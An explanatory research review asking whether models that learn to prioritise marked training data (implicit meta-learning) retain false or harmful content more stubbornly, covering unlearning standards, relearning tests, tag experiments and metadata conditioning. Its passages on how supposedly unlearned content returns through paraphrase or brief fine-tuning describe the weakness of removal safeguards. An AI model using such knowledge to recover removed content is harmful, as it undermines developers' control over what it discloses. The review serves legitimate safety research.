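# Whether learning to prioritise some training data makes unwanted content harder to remove

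## How training data enters a model, and what counts as removing it

A large language model is a program that predicts text, and most of what it can state about the world comes from the documents it was trained on. Some of those documents contain errors, private details or instructions for causing harm, so developers sometimes want to remove content from a finished model. Experiments suggest that a model can learn, during ordinary training, which features mark a document as useful, and that it then learns more from later documents with those features. If so, the model might learn a falsehood more strongly from a document with those features, which could make the falsehood harder to remove. No published experiment appears to test this full claim, and whether it holds may depend on how it is defined.

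Suppose the training data for a new model includes many encyclopedia-like pages, which help to predict other text. A page about Cleopatra, for example, makes quizzes, essays and news stories that mention her easier to predict. Anonymous forum posts help much less. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) draws the same contrast between Wikipedia and the forum 4chan. If the model picks up this pattern, the layout or web address of an encyclopedia page becomes a *usefulness indicator*, a feature that has gone with content useful for predicting other training data. The model's tendency to take in more from pages with that feature is a *learned priority*. The model then trains on an encyclopedia-like page that wrongly gives the founding year of the World Health Organization (WHO) as 1949 instead of 1948.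 According to the claim, developers who later try to remove this error will find it harder than if the same sentence had come from a forum post.

To measure whether a model "takes in" a document, we need a definition. Krasheninnikov and colleagues say a model *internalises* a document to the extent that it treats the content as true when it answers related questions. A model that had internalised their example sentence, "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", would direct a traveller to Rome to see the tower. In the WHO case, a model that had internalised the false page would say the organisation was nine years old in 1958, instead of ten. A model that could recite the page word for word but still gave the correct age would have memorised the page without internalising it.

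### From a document to the weights

A model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, its *weights*. Given the start of a text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The *loss* on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that did come next. If the model gives "1949" a probability of 1%, the loss there is about 4.6; at 50% it is about 0.7. The *gradient* is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry says how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. A *training step* moves every weight a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

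new weights = old weights − η × gradient

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. In practice each step averages the gradient over a batch of documents.

The step that makes "1949" more likely also changes weights that matter for other sentences, so the sentence about the WHO is not stored in a place of its own. For small steps, training on a document A changes the loss on another text B by roughly −η times the dot product of their gradients. If the gradients point in similar directions, a step on A lowers the loss on B too. *Gradient alignment* is the degree to which this happens. Two pages can therefore contain the same false sentence but differ in how much a step on each shifts the answers to questions about the WHO. A learned priority could consist only of such a difference, with no judgement about sources anywhere in the model. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the process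 that would produce it *implicit meta-learning* (IML), in which ordinary training changes how much a model learns from later data without anyone having designed it to.

Developers train a model in stages. *Pretraining* uses a very large collection of internet text and gives the model most of its knowledge. *Fine-tuning* continues with the same kind of training step on a smaller, chosen dataset, for example to make the answers more helpful or less dangerous. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that the standard pretraining objective treats all data as equally high in quality. A model that learned to prioritise some sources would therefore be using a ranking that the developers never specified.

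The same review collects evidence that fine-tuning often changes a model only superficially. Several of the studies it cites describe the result as a thin wrapper around what the model learned in pretraining, and skills that a fine-tuned model seems to have lost tend to return after a specialised prompt or a little more training. The review also cites a study in which fine-tuning did add new capabilities, so the wrapper description is incomplete. Pretrained content is already hard to remove, whatever its source, so evidence for the claim would have to show that content is harder to remove when it arrives with the marks than when the same content arrives without them.

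This all concerns information in the weights. A user can also paste the false page into the *prompt*, the text the model receives along with a question, and the model may then answer "1949" for as long as the page stays there. Deleting the page ends its influence, because the weights never changed. A model may well rely on encyclopedia-like text in its prompt too, but that is a separate phenomenon. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues moved their test statements into the prompt, they saw ordinary learning from context and no IML.

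### Three remedies

*Corrective training* means further training on data that contradicts or replaces the unwanted content, here a set of pages that give 1948. It uses the ordinary training step. Because the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to one, raising the probability of "1948" tends to lower that of "1949". The method is harder to apply when the unwanted content has no obvious replacement, as with a recipe for a nerve agent, than when it is a false date that can be corrected.

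*Unlearning*, in the broad sense common in the literature, means changing a trained model so as to remove chosen content without training it again from the start. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, separate it from model editing, which aims at a new answer fixed in advance, whereas unlearning need not replace the old answer with anything. The developers specify a *forget set*, the data whose effect should go, and a *retain set*, on which performance should stay as it was. The simplest method, gradient ascent, flips the sign of the training step so that the loss on the forget set rises. Used alone it often damages the rest of the model, because a document about the WHO consists mostly of words that have nothing to do with the error. A common variant therefore minimises

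−(loss on forget set) + α × (loss on retain set)

and α sets how strongly the method protects everything else. Other methods leave the output probabilities alone and disturb the model's internal activations on prompts about the target topic.

*Retraining without the data* is the remedy that works by construction. The developers drop the false page and train a new model from the beginning, so the page never affects its weights. But retraining is expensive, and Qiu and colleagues, who reviewed more than 180 papers, call it impractical for large models. They add that outside auditors usually cannot see the training data. Retraining also requires finding the unwanted documents, and *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* treats filtering harmful text as an open problem, partly because whether a passage is harmful often depends on its context. For large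 models, retraining therefore serves mainly as a point of comparison, and a model trained from the start without the unwanted data is called the *retrained baseline*.

### Three standards of success

The easiest standard to check is *non-disclosure*, which means that the model stops stating the unwanted content. The developers ask for the WHO's founding year in various wordings and count how often the model answers "1949". Yoon, Jun and No argue in *Position* (2026) that most evaluations of unlearning in language models work this way. They concede that this is often enough, since the main risk in many deployments is that a user sees the content. But a model that refuses every question about the WHO gets a perfect score, and paraphrasing a question or asking it in another language often brings back supposedly forgotten content.

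A stricter standard is that nobody can recover the content with little effort. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) shows that a model can meet the non-disclosure standard and still fail this one. Deeb and Roger gathered facts that a model had learned in pretraining, such as the years of major twentieth-century events, and chose them so that knowing some would not help anyone guess the rest. They applied unlearning to all of them, and two of their three methods reduced the model's accuracy markedly, enough to meet the non-disclosure standard. They then fine-tuned the model on 628 of the facts and tested it on 157 that the fine-tuning had left out. Accuracy on those 157 returned to at least 88% of its level before unlearning. The fine-tuning could not have taught the missing answers, so most of them must have been in the weights all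 along.

Deeb and Roger also give this standard an exact form, and their illustration happens to be the WHO's founding year. Imagine a world in which the correct answer was 1949. If removal is complete, the weights afterwards should not differ in any predictable way between that world and ours. In the language of information theory, the mutual information between the final weights and the answer is zero. (The definition covers only facts that are practically impossible to guess. Anyone with a rough sense of history can rule out 1648.)

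In a *relearning test*, which is more direct, researchers train the model briefly after removal and check whether the content returns faster than it would in a model that never had it. The comparison is essential because any model can learn a date after enough training steps. Deeb and Roger object that the number of steps alone cannot show whether the information was hidden or gone. Recent work uses a retrained model as the reference. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) fine-tunes an unlearned model on harmless data that excludes the target content, and defines the ideal as a retrained model that does not recover the target under the same treatment. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) does something similar for knowledge-graph embeddings, which are numerical representations of facts stored as links between entities. It gives the unlearned and retrained models the same extra fine-tuning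 and compares them.

That leads to the third standard, a *match with the retrained baseline*. Two training runs on identical data give slightly different weights, because the starting values and the order of the batches vary at random, so the formal definitions compare distributions of models. In the general version that Yoon and colleagues set out, removal succeeds approximately if

distance(distribution of unlearned models, distribution of retrained models) ≤ τ

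for a chosen tolerance τ. The distance may compare weights or it may compare behaviour, and the choice matters: two models can answer a given set of questions alike and still respond differently to more training. Where nobody can afford the baseline, the authors would accept a stated proxy, such as a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from before the content came in, a smaller-scale retraining study, or a rerun of the fine-tuning stage alone if that is where the content entered.

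A model can meet one of these standards and fail another. Suppose the developers remove the false page perfectly, but many other pages had copied its error. The retrained baseline may then still output "1949", and an unlearned model that matches it will fail on non-disclosure. If the unlearned model instead outputs "I don't know", it passes on non-disclosure but doesn't match a baseline trained on plenty of correct pages, which would output "1948". *Persistence*, meaning how much of the content's effect survives a given amount of later training or unlearning, can therefore differ for the same model depending on the standard used to measure it.

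### Undoing examples or removing knowledge

The copied error shows that the request is ambiguous. The developers might want to undo the effect of one page, or to rid the model of the belief that the WHO dates from 1949. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) argue in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* that the literature has used one word for both. *Untraining* reverses the effect of training on the particular examples in the forget set, and the result is compared with a model trained on everything else. *Unlearning*, in their narrower sense, treats the forget set as a sample of a larger concept or behaviour, and the result is compared with a model that never trained on any instance of that concept.

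A dataset of shapes illustrates the difference between untraining and unlearning. Suppose the forget set holds two circles and a star. After perfect untraining, the model still gets the two circles right because many other circles remain in the data, but it gets the star wrong because few other stars remain. After unlearning, it fails on both circles and stars. The two goals coincide when the forget set contains every instance of the concept. They differ most when the forget set contains only examples that the model would have predicted correctly without training on them, because untraining then requires almost no change to the model while unlearning requires a large one.

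The claim about learned priorities mainly concerns untraining. The model prioritises documents by their marks, so the question is how a particular document's effect on the model differs with and without the mark. Triantafillou and colleagues use the term *cross-influence* for the change in the probability of a correct prediction on one example when a different example is added to the training data. A learned priority would give marked documents stronger cross-influence on related questions. The retrained baseline for the WHO page would keep the priority, because its training data still includes all the sound encyclopedia pages and omits only the false one.

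The claim applies less to harmful knowledge spread over thousands of textbooks, papers and posts, where it would matter to the extent that marked documents supplied much of that knowledge. Experiments cited by Triantafillou and colleagues found that methods designed for untraining can fail badly when the forget set covers only part of the corrupted data, so a developer who has found one bad page should be wary of assuming that it is the only one. Most papers still use "unlearning" for both goals, so the word is best read in its broad sense unless a paper specifies the narrow one.

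### The links in the claim

For the WHO page to be harder to remove because of where it appeared, at least two conditions must hold. First, a model must be able to learn from ordinary training that certain marks go with useful content, and then internalise more from new documents that carry those marks. Krasheninnikov and colleagues report such an effect in toy datasets with artificial marks. Second, this effect must also arise in real training, where the marks are web addresses and house styles, no source is perfectly reliable, and the same fact appears in many places.

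The priority must also make removal harder. If the same false sentence appears on a marked page and an unmarked one, and both get the same remedy with the same effort, more of the marked version should survive by whichever standard the developers have chosen. If it survives only because it started out stronger, a developer with a fixed budget will still call it harder to remove. Someone who wants to know whether the model stores the content differently will insist that both versions start at equal strength.

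## Testing whether a model has learned to prioritise marked data

Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested for a learned priority by marking data with random strings of six characters. These strings had no meaning before the experiment, so if a model treats two of them differently, the reason must lie in the training that the researchers gave it. A direct comparison of encyclopedia pages with forum posts could not establish a learned priority, because the two kinds of text differ in vocabulary, accuracy and how many other documents repeat them, and any of these could change how much a model learns. Pretraining data also includes a good deal of text about how reliable encyclopedias are, so a model could favour them before the researchers train it.

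### The two-stage experiment

The model's task is to identify the person behind an alias. The researchers took 4,000 of the most read-about people in a historical database, half of them women, and replaced most of their names with random strings such as "xyz". They wrote six questions about each person, covering gender, dates of birth and death, region, occupation and nationality. They also made the dates less precise, so that "1812" became "19 century", because an exact birthday can identify a person on its own.

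The training data contains two kinds of document. A *definition* consists of a tag, an alias and a name, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". The other kind is a question with its answer, in which the alias replaces the name. The *reliable tag* marks definitions that fit the answers elsewhere in the data, and the *unreliable tag* marks definitions that contradict them. Because definitions and questions are in separate documents, the model can connect them only through what it has stored in its weights.

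The main runs fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an openly available language model with 2.8 billion weights, on the usual next-token objective. In Stage 1 the model trains on "qwerty xyz Cleopatra" and on five of the six questions about xyz. One of them is "What did xyz do?", with the answer "Queen". A model that has linked xyz to Cleopatra can use what it learned about her in pretraining to predict that answer, so the definition is useful. Another alias, abc, has a definition that carries the unreliable tag and names Socrates. But the answers about abc describe someone who lived in the nineteenth century, so linking abc to Socrates makes them harder to predict. The model trains on all the Stage 1 data 20 times.

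Stage 2 introduces new people and new aliases but keeps the tags. A definition with the reliable tag links "bgn" to Charles Darwin, and one with the unreliable tag links "qwe" to Marie Curie. All the definitions in this stage are correct. The Stage 2 training data contains no questions, so the loss does not reward the model for treating the two tags differently. After ten passes, the researchers ask all six questions about each new alias and count the answers that match exactly. If Stage 1 had taught the model only about the Stage 1 aliases, the model should do equally well on "bgn" and "qwe".

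| Stage | Definition in training | Questions in training | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliable tag, correct | Yes | 1,000 |
| 1 | Unreliable tag, wrong | Yes | 1,000 |
| 1 | None | Yes, with an alias | 400 |
| 1 | None | Yes, with the real name | 400 |
| 2 | Reliable tag, correct | No | 320 |
| 2 | Unreliable tag, correct | No | 320 |
| 2 | Never-seen tag, correct | No | 320 |
| Neither | None | No | 240 |

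Accuracy on the last group is a baseline for guessing. The model has no information about those aliases, but it still gets some answers right because some questions, such as those about gender, have few plausible answers.

The researchers ran the experiment with 20 random seeds, each with new aliases, new tags and a new division of people into groups, so the result cannot be due to a quirk of one string or an unusually easy set of people. Each run takes about six hours on one graphics processor, so a developer could realistically repeat the test on another model of that size.

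### What the model did with each tag

In Stage 1, the model did better on the held-back questions when an alias had a correct definition than when it had none. It did slightly worse with a wrong definition than with none, which means that it internalised even wrong definitions to some extent, although doing so hurt its predictions on the training questions.

In Stage 2, the model answered more questions correctly about people whose definitions had the reliable tag than about people whose definitions had the unreliable tag. This gap is the evidence for IML. Krasheninnikov and colleagues plot the gap without giving a number, and call it "small but significant".

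Within each stage, the training losses on definitions with the two tags were essentially identical, so the model had learned to reproduce both kinds of definition equally well. The only difference was how much it used each kind to answer questions. A developer who monitored the training loss, or tested whether the model could recite a document, would have concluded that the tag made no difference.

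The researchers also asked about the aliases more directly, with questions unlike any in training, such as "What is the name of xyz?" Overall accuracy was lower than on the ordinary questions, but the gap between the tags was considerably wider. The effect therefore extends beyond the six kinds of question the model was trained on.

Stage 2 also included definitions with a third tag, which had not appeared in Stage 1, so the model had not learned to favour or discount it. On the direct question "What is the name of xyz?", the model nevertheless did better with these definitions than with those that carried the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues say they are unsure why.

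If we treat the never-seen tag as neutral, this test does not show that the model had learned to take in more from the reliable source. It learned less from both familiar sources than from the one with the new tag, and least from the unreliable one. This matters for the claim about removal, because the model would then learn a falsehood on an encyclopedia-like page no more firmly than the same falsehood on an unfamiliar kind of page.

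But the result depends on how the training was arranged. When the researchers mixed the data from both stages into a single run, the model internalised definitions with the reliable tag more than those with the new one. The two-stage model may have tied the reliable tag too closely to the kinds of question it practised in Stage 1, a limit that would not apply to a new tag, but nobody seems to have tested this. A repeat of the experiment would need a neutral tag, because comparing only the reliable and unreliable tags cannot show whether the model gives extra weight to the first or less weight to the second.

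### When the tag and the evidence disagree

In the experiments so far, the tags perfectly predicted whether a definition was correct. The researchers then made the tags imperfect by adding two groups to Stage 1: people with wrong definitions under the reliable tag, and people with correct definitions under the unreliable tag. They varied α, the share of reliable-tag definitions that were correct, and set the share of unreliable-tag definitions that were wrong to the same value. The tags carry no information about correctness at α = 0.5 and predict it perfectly at α = 1.

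At α = 0.5, the model ignored the tags, as it should. Whichever tag a definition had, the model internalised it more when the answers about the same alias agreed with it. As α rose, the difference in internalisation between the two tags grew. At α = 0.95, the tag had more effect than the evidence. When asked "Who is xyz?", the model named the person in the definition more often when the definition was wrong but had the reliable tag than when it was right but had the unreliable one.

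To see how strong this effect is, suppose that abc now has the reliable tag and is still defined as Socrates. Five answers in the training data contradict this definition, and the model sees each of them 20 times. Even so, the model is more likely to answer that abc is Socrates than to answer according to a correct definition that has the wrong tag, even though five answers support the correct one.

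This is the closest the paper comes to testing whether marked content resists correction, but it doesn't answer that question, for two reasons. First, the contradicting answers were in the data from the start, whereas a correction arrives after the model has learned the error. Second, the answers contradicted the definitions only indirectly. A model that reads that abc lived in the nineteenth century has to recall when Socrates lived to notice a conflict, and five coarse answers rarely identify anyone. When definitions were wrong, the model never named the person whom the answers fitted. A plain statement that abc is not Socrates might have had a stronger effect.

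### What strengthens or weakens the effect

Larger models show more IML. Within the Pythia family, the effect first becomes noticeable at one billion parameters. This may be due more to larger models' general knowledge than to a greater ability to judge sources, since a model that has not learned when Socrates lived cannot detect that a definition is misleading.

Smaller batches also strengthen the effect, at least down to a point. In single-run training of a one-billion-weight Pythia model, the gap narrowed as each training step used more documents, and it effectively disappeared when every step used the whole dataset. The trend may have started to reverse at the smallest batch size, 32 documents.

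IML depends on the order of words inside a definition. The model shows clear IML when the name comes last, whether the tag or the alias comes first. When the alias follows the name, the model mostly learns nothing it can use. This fits an earlier finding, the reversal curse, that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". The most informative case for real documents puts the tag at the end, after the alias and the name. In that case, the effect disappeared on the direct questions and was weaker but still present on the ordinary ones.

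One possible reason is that these models predict text from left to right, so a tag that comes after a definition cannot influence the model's prediction of the name in it. A mark at the bottom of a page should therefore matter less than one at the top, such as a headline or a web address. This cannot be the whole explanation, though, because some of the effect remained on the ordinary questions.

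The effect also depends on how much the model needs the definitions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found this in a small number task (described below), where adding more training questions about each alias easily raised accuracy to 99%. Correct definitions then stopped making a difference in either stage. A model that can learn everything from the questions gains nothing by learning which definitions to use. On the web, many pages repeat the same well-known fact, so a model may gain less from learning which sources are reliable than it would in a dataset where each alias has one definition.

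### Other models and other kinds of data

The researchers repeated the language experiment with the larger GPT-Neo models and the seven-billion-weight version of Llama 2, and found IML in both. They also built a harder dataset from questions about films, books and other creative works. Pythia-2.8B showed the effect on this dataset too, though the gap on ordinary questions was smaller, and only the largest GPT-Neo model showed it. Results were mixed for T5-3B, which has a different architecture that reads the whole input before writing any output. With two-stage training, the effect appeared on the data about people but not on the data about creative works. With a single training run, something like the effect appeared on both datasets, but accuracy was falling at the same time, and the researchers say it is unclear what was happening.

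All those models had been pretrained. To test whether IML requires the knowledge gained from pretraining, the team trained a very small model from scratch on the number task. Each alias stands for an integer between 0 and 99, and each question asks whether that integer appears in a list of eight. The dataset has 8,000 aliases and, as before, some definitions are right and some are wrong. The effect appeared across 50 seeds, so a model can learn to prioritise marked data without background knowledge of people, sources or truth.

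Another version of the experiment used images instead of language. An alias is a three-by-three grid of handwritten digits, and its meaning is a grid of labels. A definition shows all nine labels and has a row of black and white squares at the top, which serves as the tag. A question highlights one digit and asks for its label. The network, an image classifier with 28.6 million weights, also did better on aliases introduced with the reliable pattern, provided that the data contained at least 50 aliases with their meanings, and the gap grew as that number rose. The language models had gone through the same documents 10 or 20 times, which is unusual in pretraining, so there was a worry that the effect depended on repetition. The image network showed the effect even though it received freshly sampled examples at every step and almost never saw the same one twice.

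Other groups have found similar effects with different designs. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people and two sets of fictional newspapers, A and B. Each person had two biographies, one from a newspaper in each set, that disagreed on every detail. For some people, the training data also included biographies with no named source, most of which agreed with set A. For the rest, the newspaper's name was the only clue to which biography was right. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 on all the biographies and checked which version the model assigned a higher probability.

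When the unsourced biographies split evenly, the model showed almost no preference. As the majority for set A grew, the model increasingly preferred set A's version of the people with no supporting evidence. With a nine-to-one majority, this preference grew gradually and levelled off around the tenth pass through the data. The preference also appeared when the mark was not a fixed string. In another version, every biography cited the same newspaper, and the two sets differed only in whether the volume number was above or below 1,000.

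Li and colleagues also moved the newspaper's name from the start to the end of each biography. The model's internal representations then no longer separated the two sets of newspapers, which agrees with the finding on word order. Unlike the measure in the IML experiment, theirs shows which of two conflicting versions prevails. That version could prevail because the model learned more strongly from set A or because it learned more weakly from set B.

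*Taken out of context* (2023) describes a related test with fictional chatbots. A reliable source says that a chatbot performs one task, and an unreliable source says that it performs another. For some chatbots, the training data also includes demonstrations that show which source is right. The test is whether the model follows the reliable source on chatbots with no demonstrations. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites both this paper and the IML paper as showing that models internalise more from reliable sources.

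Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the two-stage experiment in 2025 or 2026. The original used models far smaller than today's leading ones. The effect grew with model size, so it could be stronger in current systems, but nobody seems to have published a run at that scale.

### Learning to learn, by design and by accident

The name "implicit meta-learning" invites a comparison with methods that engineers built to make models learn better. The best known is MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), from 2017. MAML looks for starting weights θ from which one training step does as much good as possible. For each of many small tasks, it minimises

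loss on test examples at (θ − η × gradient on training examples)

so the quantity it minimises already includes a trial step. Reptile, a simpler method from 2018, takes several ordinary steps on one task, moves the starting weights part of the way towards the result, and goes on to the next task.

In the IML experiment, the model also ends Stage 1 with weights from which later steps generalise better, in that it learns more from data carrying the tag that used to be correct. But its objective contains no trial step, only next-token prediction. Krasheninnikov and colleagues attribute the outcome to properties of the data that they admit they do not yet fully understand. The finding matters outside the laboratory because a developer would know if they had used MAML, but could easily set off IML without noticing.

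### The gradient-alignment hypothesis

One possible explanation is that Stage 1 changes the alignment between the gradients of definitions and questions. The IML paper draws on work by Smith and colleagues (2021), who showed that training in small batches has a slight built-in tendency to make the gradients of different batches more alike.

A case with two documents, A and B, shows where this tendency comes from. Write g_A and g_B for their gradients. Compare two steps that use one document each with two steps that both use the average of the two. In the one-at-a-time version, the second gradient is computed after the first step has already moved the weights. Averaged over the two possible orders, and leaving out terms smaller than η², this moves the weights by an extra

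−(η²/8) × gradient of ‖g_A − g_B‖²

which is a small push towards weights where g_A and g_B differ less. If every step uses the whole dataset, the extra term is absent.

According to the hypothesis, Stage 1 moves the model's weights to a region where the gradient of a reliable-tag definition resembles the gradients of questions about the same alias. Unreliable-tag definitions don't develop this resemblance, because the gradients of their questions point in a different direction. When the model later trains on a reliable-tag definition linking "bgn" to Darwin, the step that makes the definition more probable also shifts the model's answers about bgn towards Darwin.

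The batch-size result supports this, since the effect faded as batches grew and effectively disappeared with full batches. It is not conclusive, because larger batches also remove other kinds of randomness from training. More direct support comes from gradients that Krasheninnikov and colleagues computed for the new definitions and the corresponding questions, after Stage 1 and before any Stage 2 training. The two gradients had a higher dot product and a higher cosine similarity (which compares directions and ignores lengths) when the definitions had the reliable tag.

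A higher dot product means that a small training step on the definition lowers the loss on the question more. Finding a higher dot product under the reliable tag is therefore close to observing IML again by another method, and it does not explain why Stage 1 produced the effect.

One measurement also went against the hypothesis. The tendency that Smith and colleagues describe acts on the squared distance between gradients, but for the new definitions this distance was no smaller under the reliable tag, and if anything it was larger. The researchers think this is because gradients under the reliable tag were longer, which increases the distance even when the directions agree. For the old Stage 1 definitions, all three measures came out as predicted. The longer gradients might themselves be part of the explanation, because in a batch that contains both tags, a document with a longer gradient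 has more influence on the step.

### The selective-retrieval hypothesis

Another possible explanation is that the model stores reliable and unreliable definitions equally firmly, but uses only the reliable ones when it answers. On this view, the model stores definitions slightly differently depending on their tag, and during Stage 1 it learns to use the reliable ones and ignore the others. New definitions in Stage 2 are stored near old ones with the same tag, so the model treats them the same way.

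If that were right, then when the model is asked about an alias, its internal activations should show which tag introduced it. Researchers test for this with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to read one piece of information from the activations. For definitions in the order tag, alias, name, the probe failed even though IML was present. In their 2024 summary of the work, Krasheninnikov and colleagues conclude that the model probably does not suppress unreliable definitions when it answers questions, and that the hypothesis is "wrong / incomplete as stated".

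A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the information may be there in a form that a simple classifier cannot read. But simple probes can detect when a model learned something, even if the model has no need to keep that information. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, fine-tuned a one-billion-weight Llama model on six similar sets of questions about aliases, one set after another. Probes could tell aliases in the first set from those in the last with about 90% accuracy, when tested on aliases they had not been trained on. After 30 further passes over all six sets mixed together, accuracy was still about 63%, where guessing gives 50%. The study did not test whether probes can detect which source the model learned something from, and it did not retest IML.

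The two hypotheses can both be true, since gradient alignment would explain how training produces the priority and selective retrieval describes a form it could take in the weights. But they suggest different problems for anyone who wants to remove content. If gradient alignment is the better account, a marked falsehood has changed the model's answers more than an unmarked one from the start. If selective retrieval is the better account, an unmarked falsehood could remain unused in the weights and appear in the model's answers once something causes the model to retrieve it.

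### Does the model just learn what the tags mean?

A simpler account is that the model learns to read the reliable tag as "is" and the unreliable tag as "is not". It then trains on "bgn is Darwin" and "qwe is not Curie", so it links only bgn to its accompanying name. *Out-of-Context Abduction* offers a version of this idea, in which the model infers a source's reliability as a hypothesis that explains its training data.

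Krasheninnikov and colleagues accept this as an interpretation but doubt that it explains the result. Knowing what a tag means would help a model interpret a definition in its prompt, but it is much less obvious why that knowledge should affect how a training step changes the weights, since the step only has to make the definition itself more probable.

Later work gives some reason to share the doubt. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports fine-tuning models on documents that contained invented facts and clear warnings that the documents were false. When asked, the models easily identified the warnings and said the documents were untrustworthy. Training still instilled the false beliefs, and the warnings weakened them only when the facts were egregiously false. The comparison is loose because those documents were much richer than a three-word definition, but it suggests that a label's meaning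 has little effect by itself, and that a mark may have to prove useful or useless in the training data before it affects what a model learns.

### What the experiment leaves open

Krasheninnikov and colleagues consider the lack of a conclusive explanation the main limitation of their work. Without a settled mechanism, it is hard to predict which marks in real data would produce the effect, or how large it would be. They also test for internalising in several ways but do not formally define it, and in the later summary they ask whether IML can be precisely separated from more "mundane" forms of generalisation.

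The data are also very simple. Each definition has three parts, and the tag is always in the same place and, in the main experiment, never wrong in Stage 1. The researchers say the important next step is to use real training data.

The researchers ended the experiment after Stage 2, once they had measured how much the model had taken in under each tag. They did not then train it on corrections about bgn and qwe, apply an unlearning method to either, or check which came back sooner. The saved models from such a run would be a natural starting point for that test, because the two sets of definitions differ only in their tag.

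## Looking for learned priorities in ordinary pretraining

In the tag experiment, the researchers controlled exactly what each tag appeared with. Web pages carry no such tags. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) point out in *URLs Help, Topics Guide* that developers usually discard each document's source, date and topic before pretraining, so most models don't even see a page's address. For these models, the only marks of an encyclopedia-like page are in the text itself, such as its layout and tone.

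Several groups have restored source marks to training data and pretrained models on it. These experiments are closer to real training than the tag experiment, but most measure how much a model learns overall rather than from each source, so they give only indirect evidence of a learned priority.

### Useful facts among junk

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of invented people to find out how many facts a model can hold. Each biography gives details such as a birth date, a university and an employer, and the wording varies from copy to copy. Because the researchers drew the details at random, they could calculate that each person's details contain about 47.6 bits of information, excluding the name. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers.

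To measure how much a model had stored, they added up its loss on the words that state facts. They ignored the other words, since predicting the phrase "was born on" requires no knowledge of anybody. For one person,

bits stored = 47.6 − (total loss on the facts) / ln 2

A model that assigns equal probability to all the possible details scores zero. A model that correctly predicts everything about a person except which of two universities they attended has a loss of ln 2, so it scores 46.6. The researchers added a similar term for names, summed over all the people, and divided by the number of weights. At best, models stored about two bits per weight after training on each person 1,000 times, and about one bit after 100 times.

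The researchers then added junk data, so that only one token in eight came from the useful biographies, though each useful person still appeared 100 times. The junk described people drawn from a pool of 100 million, few of whom appeared more than once. Storage of the useful facts fell by a factor of about 20. Putting the same special token at the start of every useful biography raised storage about tenfold, to roughly half its level without junk. The token eliminated the loss when each useful person appeared 300 times, while storage without it was still slightly reduced after 1,000 appearances.

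This marker fits the definition of a usefulness indicator because a marked biography helps to predict the same person's other biographies, while a junk biography helps to predict almost nothing. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that models can detect which web domains are rich in knowledge and prioritise them on their own. But usefulness here comes from repetition, not truth, so a rumour copied across many sites would also qualify.

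The experiment also doesn't show how the model uses the marker. According to a footnote, marking all the junk works too. In that version the useful biographies are unmarked, so the model may be learning less from marked documents instead of more. The result with the never-seen tag was ambiguous in the same way. Alternatively, the marker may only help the model keep the two kinds of text apart, so that training on junk disturbs the useful facts less. A direct test would introduce new people after this training, some with the marker and some without, and repeat them equally often.

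### Putting the web address back

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, used real web text instead of invented biographies. Their method, MeCo (metadata conditioning then cooldown), puts the domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90% of training. The model sees the domain name but isn't trained to predict it. The last 10% of training uses plain documents, because a model trained only with domain names does much worse without them.

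A model with 1.6 billion weights, trained with MeCo on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7% on ten standard tests. An ordinary model scored 55.7% with the same data and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so MeCo needed a third less data for the same result. MeCo also helped models of other sizes, from 600 million to 8 billion weights, and models trained on two other collections of web text. The researchers had the resources for only one run of each experiment, though they estimate that the variation between runs would be small.

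They then replaced each domain name with a random string, using the same string for every page from a site. The average was again 56.7%, so the benefit doesn't depend on the meaning of names like "wikipedia". This is compatible with a learned priority, since the tags in the IML experiment were random strings too. But model-written labels for each document's topic, such as "technology leader biography", worked almost as well, at 56.6%. Topic labels don't identify who wrote a page, although some topics may be more useful than others.

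Gao and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The model may learn to *prioritise* documents from useful sources, or the labels may help it *organise* the data into groups, regardless of which groups are better. If only the second explanation is right, an encyclopedia's address would not give a false page any extra influence on the model.

The model does learn what kind of text goes with each address. On a test of common-sense questions, it scored 60.9% when the prompt began with a trivia site's address and 53.6% when it began with 4chan's. This shows that an address can change how a model answers, but not that the model learned more from trivia pages than from 4chan pages during training.

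### Why quality scores matter

If prioritising explains the gain, a label for a document's quality should help at least as much as an address, because it gives the model the ranking directly. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi tested this with a model of 1.5 billion weights and a collection of educational web pages. With full web addresses, the model needed only 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. Quality scores gave no speed-up, and adding them to the addresses removed the addresses' benefit.

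That result is only weak evidence against prioritising. The scores were a classifier's estimate of educational value, not of usefulness for predicting other training data. A clear lesson on long division, for example, may help to predict few other pages. The collection had also dropped low-scoring pages, leaving only three score levels and little junk to discount. Finally, the classifier worked out each score from the page's text, so a model reading the same text might pick up the same information without the label. In that case, the ordinary model could already have learned to prioritise, and the label would have added nothing.

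*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with finer scores, given to one decimal place, and no longer found a null result. These scores also let a model trained on 60 billion tokens match one trained on 100 billion without them. The table gives average results on nine tests after training on 100 billion tokens, with the label placed before each document.

| Label | Possible values | Average (%) |
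|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7 |
| Full web address | One per page | 47.7 |
| Quality score, whole number | 3 | 46.6 |
| Quality score, one decimal place | About 26 | 47.3 |
| Topic and format, fixed list | 576 | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, free wording | Unlimited | 47.3 |
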